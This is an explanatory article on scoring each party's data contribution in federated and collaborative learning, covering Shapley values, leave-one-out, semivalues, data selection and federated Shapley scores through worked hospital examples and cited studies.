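# Scoring each party's data in federated and collaborative learning: Shapley values, ground truth and causal targets

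## What it means to score a party's data

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own records. The parties may be hospitals, banks or drug companies. In the earliest use, they were mobile phone owners. Collaborative learning is a wider term that also covers parties who hand their records to a coordinator they trust. Both are useful in medicine. Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that there may be many patients in total, but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot easily merge them. In September 2026, seven European hospitals were testing DataTools4Heart, a federated platform for heart data, on real clinical records, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*.

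Scoring a party's data means giving the party a number for what its data added to the joint result. Researchers call this data valuation or contribution evaluation. Parties rarely bring equal data. One hospital may hold thousands of carefully kept records, another a few hundred, and a third may hold records of mostly the same patients as a neighbouring hospital.

### One round of federated learning

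McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard recipe. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, but hospitals can follow the same steps. A coordinating computer, the server, runs the process in rounds:

1. The server sends the parties the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
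2. Each party adjusts those parameters on its own records. It goes through the records in small batches and after each batch shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the model's errors.
3. Each party sends its adjusted parameters back. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to parties with more records, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

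If party k has nₖ records out of n in total and returns parameters wₖ, the new model is w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ. For example, if one of two hospitals has 3,000 records and returns 0.80 for a parameter, and the other has 1,000 records and returns 0.40, the server sets that parameter to 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70.

Averaging two neural networks often does not give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed poorly when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it made much smaller errors on the full training set than either model alone. This is why every party starts the round from the same model.

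Pooling all the records in one place and training on them is simpler and tends to give a better model. Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, in *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. On average, pooled training did best, followed by federated averaging and then models that each hospital trained alone, though the "hospitals" were slices of one real dataset and one synthetic one. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federated projects between organisations, and heard that clients want federated training to match pooled training. Often it cannot, and the law that keeps the records apart also stops anyone from training the pooled model for comparison.

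Training can also reveal some of what is in a party's records even if the records never leave its devices. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one input for each word, where the update a phone sends back can reveal exactly which words its owner typed. An average of many parties' updates to a large neural network is harder to extract information from.

A coordinator who holds the raw records can score the parties by retraining on the combined data of any subset of them and seeing what changes. A federated server has only the updates, so it must either have the parties do more training or estimate the models that other subsets would have produced.

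### What the scores are for

The most obvious use of these scores is to set payments. Pandl, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Data Point Valuation in Decentralized Learning*, score individual data points and add up the scores, so one calculation can be used to reward both a hospital and the patients whose data it holds.

Work on "collaborative fairness", such as *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (2025), treats the shared model as the main reward and aims for each party's final performance to reflect its contribution. The server can deliberately lower the quality of a party's copy by training it on part of the data or adding noise to it.

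Scores can also identify data that make a model worse. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) scored 22 British health centres by how much their patients' data helped to predict later cancer diagnoses. The Nottingham centre's score for colon cancer was clearly negative, meaning that its data on average made the model worse. This was probably because age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer across the whole dataset, but in Nottingham the diagnosed patients were not significantly older than the healthy ones. A low score therefore flags data that do not fit the task, which need not be due to sloppy records, and someone still has to find the cause.

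A party can also free-ride, taking the shared model while contributing little or no data. Collecting data costs money, and in ordinary federated learning every party receives the same model whatever it contributed. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) show in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that under this rule self-interested parties end up contributing almost nothing. Counting records is a weak defence. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) describes a free-rider that duplicates a very small dataset until it is as large as the average party's, which no score based on size alone can detect.

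Most working networks don't score contributions. Kuo and colleagues found scoring in one real deployment, where academic researchers ran it on a system separate from the clients' network. Elsewhere, partners rely on contracts and on choosing partners of roughly their own size, partly because the party with the least or poorest data often gains the most from the shared model, and equal partners need not argue about that. As a result, very unequal partners seldom team up, though a trusted score would be most useful to them.

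### What the parties learn

A score depends on three choices: what the parties learn, how they measure the result, and how they divide the total. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of 1,000 patients whose records are used to train a model to predict heart disease. If the model instead predicted the age at which the disease begins, the same record might be worth more or less, because data have value only for a particular use.

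Most scoring schemes assume that the parties want a predictor. But hospitals often want to know what effect a drug has, which is a causal question. ICT&health's *Causal AI enables research without sharing raw data* (2026) quotes Hendro Wicaksono of Constructor University on "predicting what might happen versus understanding why it happens". *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) covers a fast-growing set of methods for learning cause and effect across institutions that cannot merge their data.

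A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. A treatment effect is the average change in an outcome when someone sets the treatment, rather than just observing who received it. It is written τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the same patient's outcome without it, and E is the average over the population.

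Suppose a drug cuts the risk of stroke from 20% to 15% in old patients and from 4% to 3% in young ones. Age influences both who gets the drug and the risk of stroke, so the causal graph has three arrows: age → drug, age → stroke and drug → stroke. With equal numbers of old and young patients, the treatment effect is the average of −5 and −1, or −3 percentage points. If doctors prescribe the drug to 80% of the old and 20% of the young, 12.6% of the patients who take it have a stroke, against 7.2% of those who do not. A predictor may correctly use the drug as a warning sign, but a hospital that treated this association as the drug's effect would conclude that the drug is harmful and withdraw it, even though it lowers the risk in both groups.

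### How to measure a coalition's result

Scoring a party's data requires comparing what different groups of parties could have achieved. A coalition is any subset of the parties, and the grand coalition is all of them. A utility function U gives each coalition a number for how good the result learned from its data is. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) sets the utility of the empty coalition at zero, and many schemes subtract a baseline for this reason. Pandl and colleagues, for instance, use the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, and subtract 0.5 because guessing achieves 0.5.

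Accuracy is the usual measure, but the parties could choose another. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored the same parties separately on accuracy, equal treatment of a protected group, stability under random noise in the inputs, and resistance to deliberate attacks. The experiments used images, text and tables, with 4 and with 20 parties. The four sets of scores were statistically uncorrelated, and a party that was valuable for accuracy could be useless or harmful on the other measures. A network that pays by accuracy therefore doesn't pay for contributions to the other three.

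Most utility functions compare the result with a stand-in for the right answer, called the ground truth. Researchers use that term for three different things.

A validation set consists of examples with known answers that nobody used for training. In *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025), the server keeps a small one to itself and tests the returned models on it after every round. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that most scoring schemes for federated learning need such an external test set. Somebody has to supply it, and the patients in it determine whose data look useful.

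A known accuracy curve is a formula that gives accuracy as a function of the number of records. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that such a curve exists and that all parties draw their records independently from the same population. Under those assumptions, the server can calculate the value of 1,000 more records without testing a model. If the assumptions fail, the curve is misleading because it gives 1,000 copied records the same value as 1,000 new ones.

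The third sense is the true quantity, such as the real treatment effect or the real causal graph. Researchers know it when they simulate the data, but hospitals do not, since it is what they are trying to find out. A validation set cannot replace it, because each patient either took the drug or did not, so no record holds the difference between the two outcomes. Qiao, Xu and Low (2023), in *Collaborative Causal Inference with Fair Incentives*, rule out scores based on validation accuracy because the true effect is unknown. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2024), in *Mechanisms for Data Sharing in Collaborative Causal Inference (Extended Version)*, draw the same contrast with Karimireddy's curve. Both groups instead judge each party's data against a pooled reference, the result learned from all the parties' data together. They argue that this is the best estimate available, since their estimators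 approach the truth as data accumulate.

### How to divide the total: three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a model to predict a disease. A and B hold the same records, perhaps because both bought the same registry, while C holds different ones. The utility is AUROC minus 0.5, so hospital A's utility of 0.20 means an AUROC of 0.70.

| Coalition | Utility |
|---|---|
| A | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 |
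| C | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.20 |
| A and C | 0.36 |
| B and C | 0.36 |
| A, B and C | 0.36 |

Adding B to A doesn't change the utility, because they hold copies of the same records. C has low utility alone, but its patients fill a gap in the others' records, so A and C together reach 0.36, more than the sum of their separate utilities, 0.30.

The easiest score is the utility each hospital achieves alone, which *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) lists as the "individual" method. It gives A 0.20, B 0.20 and C 0.10. These scores add up to 0.50, more than the 0.36 the three hospitals achieve together, because the method counts the same records twice. If a buyer paid €36,000 for the model and the hospitals split it in proportion to these scores, A and B would get €14,400 each and C would get €7,200. Without A, the model would be just as good, and C would get €12,000.

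Scoring a party's data without considering the other parties can also undervalue it. Qiao and colleagues describe a hospital where hardly any patients received the drug being studied. The hospital's own estimate of the drug's effect may be far off, but its records may greatly improve the other parties' estimates.

The leave-one-out score looks at the group instead. It is the utility lost when one party is removed from the grand coalition: LOO(i) = U(everyone) − U(everyone except i). For the three hospitals:

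- A: 0.36 − 0.36 = 0
- B: 0.36 − 0.36 = 0
- C: 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16

Now C receives the whole €36,000. A and B get nothing because each is replaceable as long as the other is there, but if both left, the model would fall to 0.10. Of the 0.36 that the hospitals achieved together, 0.20 is credited to none of them. The scores are also unstable. If A leaves, B's score rises from 0 to 0.36 − 0.10 = 0.26, though B's data has not changed.

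This is the usual complaint about the method. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) calls the method prevalent but faults it for overlooking how the parties' datasets interact. The method does account for a party's overlap with the rest of the group, but only when everyone else has already joined.

A party's marginal contribution is the gain when it joins a coalition, and hospital A's depends on which hospitals joined before it. A adds 0.20 if it joins first, 0.26 if only C has joined, and nothing if B has already joined, with or without C. Scoring A alone uses only the 0.20, and leave-one-out uses only the zero gain when A joins after both B and C. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages A's marginal contribution over every order in which the three hospitals could join.

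## The Shapley value of a dataset

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for games whose players can gain by forming coalitions. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player", meaning what a player can expect on average before anyone knows which coalition will form. Data scoring treats the parties as the players and uses the utility function in place of their winnings.

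### The formula and the three hospitals

Let the n parties join one at a time in some order, and credit each with its marginal contribution to the parties ahead of it. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. The Shapley value of party i is its average credit over all of them:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [U(P ∪ {i}) − U(P)]

The sum runs over the orders, and P is the set of parties ahead of i in each. Hospitals A, B and C can join in six orders:

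| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| C, A, B | 0.26 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The scores add up to 0.36, the utility of all three hospitals together. Of the buyer's €36,000, A and B receive €11,000 each and C receives €14,000. C's share is larger than when each hospital is scored alone and smaller than under leave-one-out. Whichever of A and B joins first gets the credit for their shared records, so on average they split it.

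Many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, because it matters who is ahead of a party but not how they lined up. Grouping the orders by the coalition S ahead of party i gives the subset form of the same formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For hospital A, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for B alone and C alone, and 1/3 for B and C together. A's score is therefore 0.20/3 + 0/6 + 0.26/6 + 0/3 = 0.11, as before.

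A party's Shapley value depends on what the others hold. If B leaves, A's score rises from 0.11 to (0.20 + 0.26)/2 = 0.23, though A's data have not changed, and C's falls slightly to 0.13. A's leave-one-out score rises by more than twice as much. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, reduce this dependence by averaging. They define a record's distributional Shapley value as its expected Shapley value over random datasets of a fixed size that contain it. This makes sense for records from a large common population, but it is harder to apply to a handful of hospitals, each unlike the others.

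### Four conditions and one formula

The case for the Shapley value rests on four conditions, which game theorists call axioms. In terms of data, they are:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the utility of the grand coalition, so nothing is left over and nobody hands out more than there is.
- **Symmetry:** two parties whose data add the same amount to every coalition of the others get the same score.
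- **Null player:** a party whose data never change any coalition's utility scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if the parties use their data for two purposes with separate utility functions, a party's score for the sum of the two is the sum of its two scores.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule meets all four axioms. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three, because Shapley combined efficiency and the null-player condition into one.

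A standard proof also gives another way to calculate the scores. For any coalition T, it uses a utility function that equals 1 when a coalition includes all of T, and 0 otherwise. Parties outside T are null players and score zero. Those inside T are interchangeable and share the total of 1 equally. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition therefore fix every score for this function. Any other utility function is a sum of multiples of such functions, so additivity fixes its scores too.

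For the three hospitals, the multiples are:

- 0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C
- −0.20 for A with B, which removes the records that their separate utilities count twice
- 0.06 for A with C and 0.06 for B with C
- −0.06 for all three

Each coalition's members split its multiple equally, so A scores 0.20 − 0.20/2 + 0.06/2 − 0.06/3 = 0.11.

*On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* points out that Shapley's original theorem covered only superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions achieve at least as much by merging as the sum of what they achieve apart. Duplicate data violate this condition, since A and B achieve 0.20 each and 0.20 together, but the proof above does not require it. The theorem also concerns a rule for all possible games, while a hospital network plays just one. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that uniqueness still holds if the conditions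 are applied only to that game, its subgames (in which only some of the players count), and their sums and differences.

### From players to training data

Two groups brought the idea to machine learning in 2019. In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou treat each source of data, which can be a single record or a set of records, as a player and use the trained predictor's performance as the utility. Jia, Dao and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, wanted such scores for a data market they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the market needed a rule for dividing the payments among the patients.

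Leave-one-out gives null players zero, treats interchangeable parties alike and adds up across utility functions, but it is not a multiple of the Shapley value, since it gives A and B nothing. Ghorbani and Zou's claim that any score meeting these three conditions must be the Shapley value up to a constant factor is therefore too strong. They left out efficiency, the condition that singles out the Shapley value, so it matters whether the parties need efficiency.

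The formula uses the utility of every coalition, and n parties form 2ⁿ coalitions because each party is either in or out. When utility means the performance of a model, every coalition except the empty one normally requires training a model from scratch. That means seven models for three hospitals, 1,023 for ten, and more than four million for the 22 British health centres that Ghorbani and Zou scored. If each of 1,000 records is a player, the number of models has 302 digits. Lin and colleagues add that computing a single utility can take hours to months for a large model, compared with milliseconds in traditional game theory.

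In practice, researchers estimate the average from a random sample of orders. Jia and colleagues give the number of orders that guarantees a chosen accuracy:

m = (2r²n/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

Here r is the range of the utility function, ε is the permitted error (the square root of the summed squared errors of all the scores) and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. With 22 parties, a utility between 0 and 0.5, and ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to about 30,000 orders. Each order requires computing 22 utilities, so the server would still train about 660,000 models.

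Jia and colleagues train fewer models by reusing each one for many comparisons. They draw random coalitions, use the resulting utilities to estimate the difference between every two parties' scores, and look for scores that fit those differences and add up to the known total. The number of utilities needed grows roughly in proportion to n(log n)², compared with n² log n for sampled orders. The last step relies on efficiency, so that property helps with computation as well as fairness.

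For some simple models, exact scores can be calculated without retraining. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts a patient's diagnosis from the most similar records. If it uses only the nearest record, one can sort the records by distance and calculate their scores in turn, starting with the farthest. Suppose the nearest and farthest of three records have the right diagnosis and the middle one has a wrong one. From nearest to farthest, their scores are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1 because the classifier diagnoses the patient correctly. The middle record scores below zero because it displaces the farthest record when the nearest is absent.

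### Questioning the conditions

Efficiency makes sense when the parties divide money, since a euro paid to A is a euro that C does not get. But the server can give all three hospitals the same model with an AUROC of 0.86, and A's copy takes nothing away from C's. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this point about machine learning in general in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* They argue that the condition comes from uses in which the total can be transferred between parties, which need not be true of accuracy. Even when the server rewards parties with models of different quality, it first rescales the scores.

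Even when there is money to divide, efficiency only requires the scores to add up to whatever the utility function measures. Suppose the buyer pays €36,000 for any model with an AUROC of at least 0.80 and nothing for a worse one. Only A with C, B with C, or all three together can then sell a model. If the hospitals use the sale price as their utility function, C gets €24,000 and A and B get €6,000 each. C got €14,000 when they split the same sum by AUROC, and both divisions meet all four conditions.

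Without efficiency, many more rules become available. Semivalues are the rules that keep the other three conditions, with two small additions: a party that adds the same amount to every coalition scores that amount, and nobody scores below zero if extra data never reduce utility. Every semivalue averages a party's marginal contributions separately for each coalition size and then takes a weighted average of the results:

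score of i = Σ wₛ · (average marginal contribution of i to coalitions of s other parties)

The weights wₛ are zero or more and add up to 1. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same weight. Data Banzhaf gives every coalition the same weight, which favours medium sizes because there are more coalitions of those sizes. Beta Shapley has two parameters that shift the weight towards small or large coalitions; Beta(4,1) favours small ones. At the extremes, scoring a party alone puts all the weight on the empty coalition, and leave-one-out puts it all on the coalition of everyone else.

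Hospital A adds 0.20 when it joins first, 0.13 on average when it joins second and nothing when it joins last. C adds 0.10, 0.16 and 0.16. The scores then come out as follows:

| Rule | Weights for joining first, second, last | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Beta(4,1) | 10/15, 4/15, 1/15 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.120 | 0.456 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.360 |
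| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.145 | 0.375 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

Beta(4,1) ranks A and B above C, while the Shapley value ranks C above both. Hospitals that want to base payments on Beta(4,1) could rescale its scores to add up to €36,000. The rescaled scores would meet the other three conditions but would no longer be additive, because only the Shapley value meets all four.

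The main advantage of semivalues is resistance to noise. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same coalition's data give slightly different models, and adding one record to a large dataset usually changes accuracy by less than the two runs differ. Yongchan Kwon and James Zou, who proposed Beta Shapley in 2022, argued that machine learning does not need the efficiency axiom and that putting extra weight on small coalitions can help to select better data. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that Data Banzhaf's scores are the most reproducible when arbitrary errors affect the utilities.

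Evidence that weighting coalitions differently from the Shapley value helps in practice is mixed. Tian and colleagues compared semivalues with different weights and found that the Shapley value did best overall. Putting more weight on small coalitions helped only when the task was to select a small share of the data, and putting more weight on large coalitions did badly whatever share was selected.

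The symmetry axiom gives an original dataset and its copy the same score. If A spent years building its registry and B bought a copy last month, A may reasonably object. One remedy is to count only the orders in which A joins before B. A then scores 0.22, B scores 0 and C still scores 0.14. This requires other evidence of who had the data first, because that can't be determined from the utilities. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an asymmetric version of Data Shapley for markets in AI models.

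The null-player condition is hard to dispute, but it is a weak constraint. B's data add nothing once A has joined, but B is not a null player because its data are useful to coalitions without A. A party that copies A's registry therefore scores 0.11 rather than zero.

Additivity suits a data market because, as Jia and colleagues point out, each buyer's application can have its own utility function, and the market can compute a contributor's share for each application separately and add the shares up. But the parties may have an aim that is not a sum. For example, if three hospitals judge a model by its lowest accuracy on any patient group, adding up a party's scores for the separate groups does not give its score for that aim. Additivity also makes a record's score for accuracy the average of its scores on the individual test patients, and the average does not show which patients the record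 helps.

### Why the highest scores need not pick the best data

Many researchers choose training data by computing Shapley values and keeping the records with the highest scores. This can go wrong, as the three hospitals show. Suppose A or B alone is worth 0.30 rather than 0.20, A and B together are also worth 0.30, and the other utilities stay the same. A and B now score (0.30 + 0.13 + 0)/3 = 0.143 each, and C scores (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.06)/3 = 0.073. A buyer who can afford only two datasets and goes by the scores would buy A and B, which are copies of each other and worth 0.30 together. A and C together are worth 0.36. The scores are correct as averages of each hospital's contribution, but the buyer needs to know how much C adds to A.

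Wang and colleagues proved a limit on how well anyone who sees only the Shapley values can tell which of two coalitions has the higher utility. Any rule for deciding, including a random one, has a lowest chance of being right over all utility functions for which the first coalition is at least as good, and a lowest chance over all those for which the second is better. These two chances add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

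This is because the scores contain much less information than the utilities. Three parties have seven utilities but only three scores, so different utility functions can give the same scores. Wang and colleagues give an example with three parties and a validation set drawn equally from three sources. In the first case, each party holds data from a different source, and a coalition's utility is its number of members divided by three. In the second, parties 1 and 2 both hold data from the same two sources, and party 3 holds data from the third. Every party scores 1/3 in both cases. Parties 1 and 2 together have a utility of 2/3 in both cases, but parties 1 and 3 together have a utility of 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second. The same theorem covers leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf.

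This is a worst-case result over all conceivable utility functions, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues also prove that the highest Shapley values pick the best data under certain conditions. One is that the dataset mixes good and bad records, that swapping a bad record for a good one never lowers utility, and that the buyer wants exactly as many records as there are good ones. Another is that the utility function has the form

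U(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

where each member i of S brings a fixed weight wᵢ and f never decreases. The hospitals in the altered example do not fit this form. A alone is worth more than C alone, so A's weight must be higher than C's, and B's must be too. A with B should then be worth at least as much as A with C, and it is not. No fixed weight can express that B is useful only when A is absent.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They took 200 training records from each of several standard datasets, estimated Shapley values for a logistic regression from 40,000 utilities, and measured accuracy on 2,000 validation records. They also drew 50,000 random subsets of each size they tested. On clean data, the records with the highest scores did about as well as an average random subset, sometimes worse, and clearly worse than the best random one. When the researchers flipped a large share of the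 labels, the highest-scoring records matched or beat the best random subset. The failure on clean data is more telling because they tested the selected records on the same validation data used to compute the scores, which normally makes a method look better.

Wang and colleagues then tried to predict when the scores will work. They made 200 noisy versions of each dataset, with up to half the labels flipped, and fitted a function of the form above to the utilities in each one. The better the fit, the closer the selected data came to the best subset found by random search. When the fit was poor, choosing the data with the highest scores sometimes worked anyway, so a poor fit predicted little. The fit is also hard to compare between datasets from different fields. It can help show which version of a hospital's data is safer to select from, but it is not much use for comparing two unrelated datasets.

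Their finding helps explain why Data Shapley does well in benchmarks. In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven scoring methods on nine datasets, mostly with 1,000 training records and a logistic regression. In one task, they gave up to 20% of the records a wrong label and tested how well each method found them. They measured this by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that were mislabelled with the share of mislabelled records that the method flagged.

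Data Shapley and Beta Shapley did reasonably well. Leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf were about as good as random scores. Leave-one-out may have done poorly because the validation set had only 100 records, so accuracy could change only in steps of one percentage point, and removing one of a thousand training records would rarely change it. The test was also unfair to Data Banzhaf, which had a budget of 1,000 trained models, while Data Shapley used at least 300 random orders with up to 1,000 models in each.

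Data-OOB, which does not use the Shapley value, was the best method for finding wrong labels. It trains many small models on random samples and checks how often the models that did not see a record predict its label. On one dataset with 20% wrong labels, its F1 score was 0.65, against 0.53 for the nearest-neighbour version of the Shapley value and 0.29 for random scores. But it was often worse than random at finding the most useful records. Jiang and colleagues tested this by deleting the highest-scoring records first and measuring how fast accuracy fell. The Shapley methods were among the best on this test. On one dataset, accuracy was at most 75% after they removed the top 20%. No method was best at every task. The deletion test also used data with 20% wrong labels, the conditions under which Wang and colleagues would expect Shapley values to work.

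In May 2026 Tian and colleagues replied with a method called NASH. They accept that the records with the highest Shapley values can be a poor selection and that no rule can recover an arbitrary utility function from the scores. But they argue that utility functions in machine learning are not arbitrary, and that the problem comes from averaging a record's effects on many different patients into one number.

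Suppose that 70% of patients have a form of a disease that either A's or B's records are enough to diagnose, and 30% have a form that only C's records cover. Utility is now the share of patients diagnosed correctly. On patients with the common form, A and B score 0.5 each and C scores 0. On the others, C scores 1. Averaged over all patients, A and B score 0.35 each and C scores 0.30. The two highest scores again belong to the duplicates, A and B, which together diagnose 70% of patients, although A and C together would diagnose everyone.

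NASH keeps a separate score for each record on every validation patient. This takes almost no extra computation, because each trained model is tested on all the patients anyway. NASH then selects records one at a time. For each patient, it adds up the scores of the records selected so far and converts the sum x to 1 − e^(−λx), which rises steeply at first and then levels off. At each step it selects the record that most raises the total of these values over all patients. With λ = 2, it first selects A, which adds 0.44. B would then add only 0.16, because A already serves patients with the common form well, while C would add 0.26, so NASH selects C.

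The result depends on λ. At λ = 0.5 the curve is nearly straight, B adds slightly more than C, and NASH selects the duplicate. Tian and colleagues report that the method beat plain Data Shapley over a wide range of λ in their tests.

The theory behind NASH assumes that each record is consistently good or bad for a given patient. Adding a good record may correct the prediction or leave it unchanged, but never spoils it. On one dataset, Tian and colleagues found that the median record broke this rule in 0.025% of the joins they sampled. This rate should be judged against the average record's net effect, which is also small because most joins change nothing. When 200 records share a total score of 1 for each correctly predicted patient, that effect is only 0.5% per join, and the violation rate is about a twentieth of it.

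Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small tables of 200 records, as Wang and colleagues had, and on larger language tasks with two models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. For the largest task, with 25,000 training texts, they estimated scores from 200 random orders without retraining the language model each time. In their main experiments, NASH selected better data than plain Data Shapley and random choice at every size they tried, both on clean data and on data with flipped labels. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 records took less than a minute once the scores were available. They report accuracy on validation data. NASH fits individual validation patients more closely than an average score can, so a separate test set would have made the comparison more convincing.

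NASH does not change the Shapley values, and Tian and colleagues suggest that parties can still use them to set payments. Payment and selection therefore need different calculations. Equal scores for A and B may split the credit for their shared records fairly, but a buyer choosing two datasets should never take both.

Both papers also score single records, and there are too many records to try every combination. A network of hospitals is usually small enough to try them all. Anyone who has computed exact Shapley values has already trained a model for every coalition, and can look up the best pair. If that takes too much computation, the buyer can first take the best single dataset, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. Choosing three hospitals out of ten this way takes 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 trained models, against 1,023 for the exact scores. In the altered example, this method selects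 A and then C.

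## Shapley scores computed during federated training

When a coordinator holds all the records, computing exact Shapley values takes only its own computing time. In federated learning, the parties must spend computing time too. To find out what hospitals A and C would have achieved without B, the server must have A and C train another model from scratch, over as many rounds as the first.

Retraining also assumes that a coalition's utility doesn't depend on the order in which its members' data arrive. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, point out that this is reasonable when a coordinator shuffles pooled records before training, but not in federated rounds. Training steps usually shrink over time to help the model converge, so the same records may move the model less in the last round than in the first. In large networks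 the server also selects only a few parties in each round, so a party's influence depends on when the server picks it.

### The federated Shapley value

Wang and colleagues score each round separately. Suppose the server selects m parties in round t. It knows the model they started from and receives m updates. For any subset S of these parties, it can average only their updates and test the resulting model on a validation set, which gives a utility Uₜ(S). For the empty subset, this is the utility of the starting model. No party has to do any extra training. A selected party's score for the round is its Shapley value in this small game:

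φᵢ(t) = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [Uₜ(S ∪ {i}) − Uₜ(S)]

The sum runs over the subsets S of the selected parties that do not contain i. Parties that the server did not select score zero for that round. A party's federated Shapley value is the sum of its scores over all rounds.

For example, suppose the server picks two of the three hospitals in each of two rounds. In round 1 it picks A and C. The starting model has a utility of 0. A's update alone would raise it to 0.12, C's alone to 0.06, and both together raise it to 0.20. In round 2 the server picks B and C. B's update alone would raise the utility from 0.20 to 0.26, C's alone to 0.28, and both together raise it to 0.30.

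| Hospital | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.12 + 0.14)/2 = 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| B | 0 | (0.06 + 0.02)/2 = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | (0.06 + 0.08)/2 = 0.07 | (0.08 + 0.04)/2 = 0.06 | 0.13 |

Each round's scores add up to that round's gain, so the totals add up to 0.30, the utility of the final model. The other Shapley conditions also hold within each round, but they may not hold across rounds. Here, A and B hold the same records, but A scores more than three times as much as B.

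The federated value also measures something different from the ordinary one, which is based on models that the other parties would have trained without A at any stage. The federated value comes from comparing versions of a single round that start from a model A may already have helped to train. In round 2, B's update adds little partly because A's identical records have already influenced the starting model.

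### Sampling the orders

With ten selected parties, the server has 1,023 combinations of updates to test in each round. To test fewer, it can sample random orders of the parties, as with the ordinary Shapley value. In each order, it adds the updates one at a time, tests the average of those added so far, and credits the change in utility to the party whose update it just added.

Wang and colleagues give the number of tests that guarantees a chosen accuracy over T rounds:

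T · m · (2r²/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

Here, ε limits the error in each party's score for a single round. As in Jia and colleagues' formula, δ is the permitted chance of a larger error and r is the range of the utility function. With ten parties, a utility between 0 and 0.5, and ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula requires about 12,000 tests per round, far more than the 1,023 needed for the exact answer. At these settings, sampling takes fewer tests than exact calculation only with 15 or more parties. The guarantee also covers only one round at a time, and over 25 rounds, errors of 0.05 could in the worst case add up to 1.25, more than the entire gain the parties have to share. Errors in different rounds usually cancel in part. In practice, researchers use far fewer orders than the formula requires, but then they have no guarantee.

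For larger groups, Wang and colleagues adapt the method of Jia and colleagues, which estimates the differences between parties' scores from random coalitions. The number of tests then grows with (log m)² instead of m log m.

### What the first experiments found

Wang and colleagues divided the training images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) among 100 parties and selected 10 parties per round. In one version, every party got a random mixture of images. In the other, meant to imitate real differences between data holders, they sorted the MNIST images by digit and gave each party two blocks of 300, so most parties held only one or two digits.

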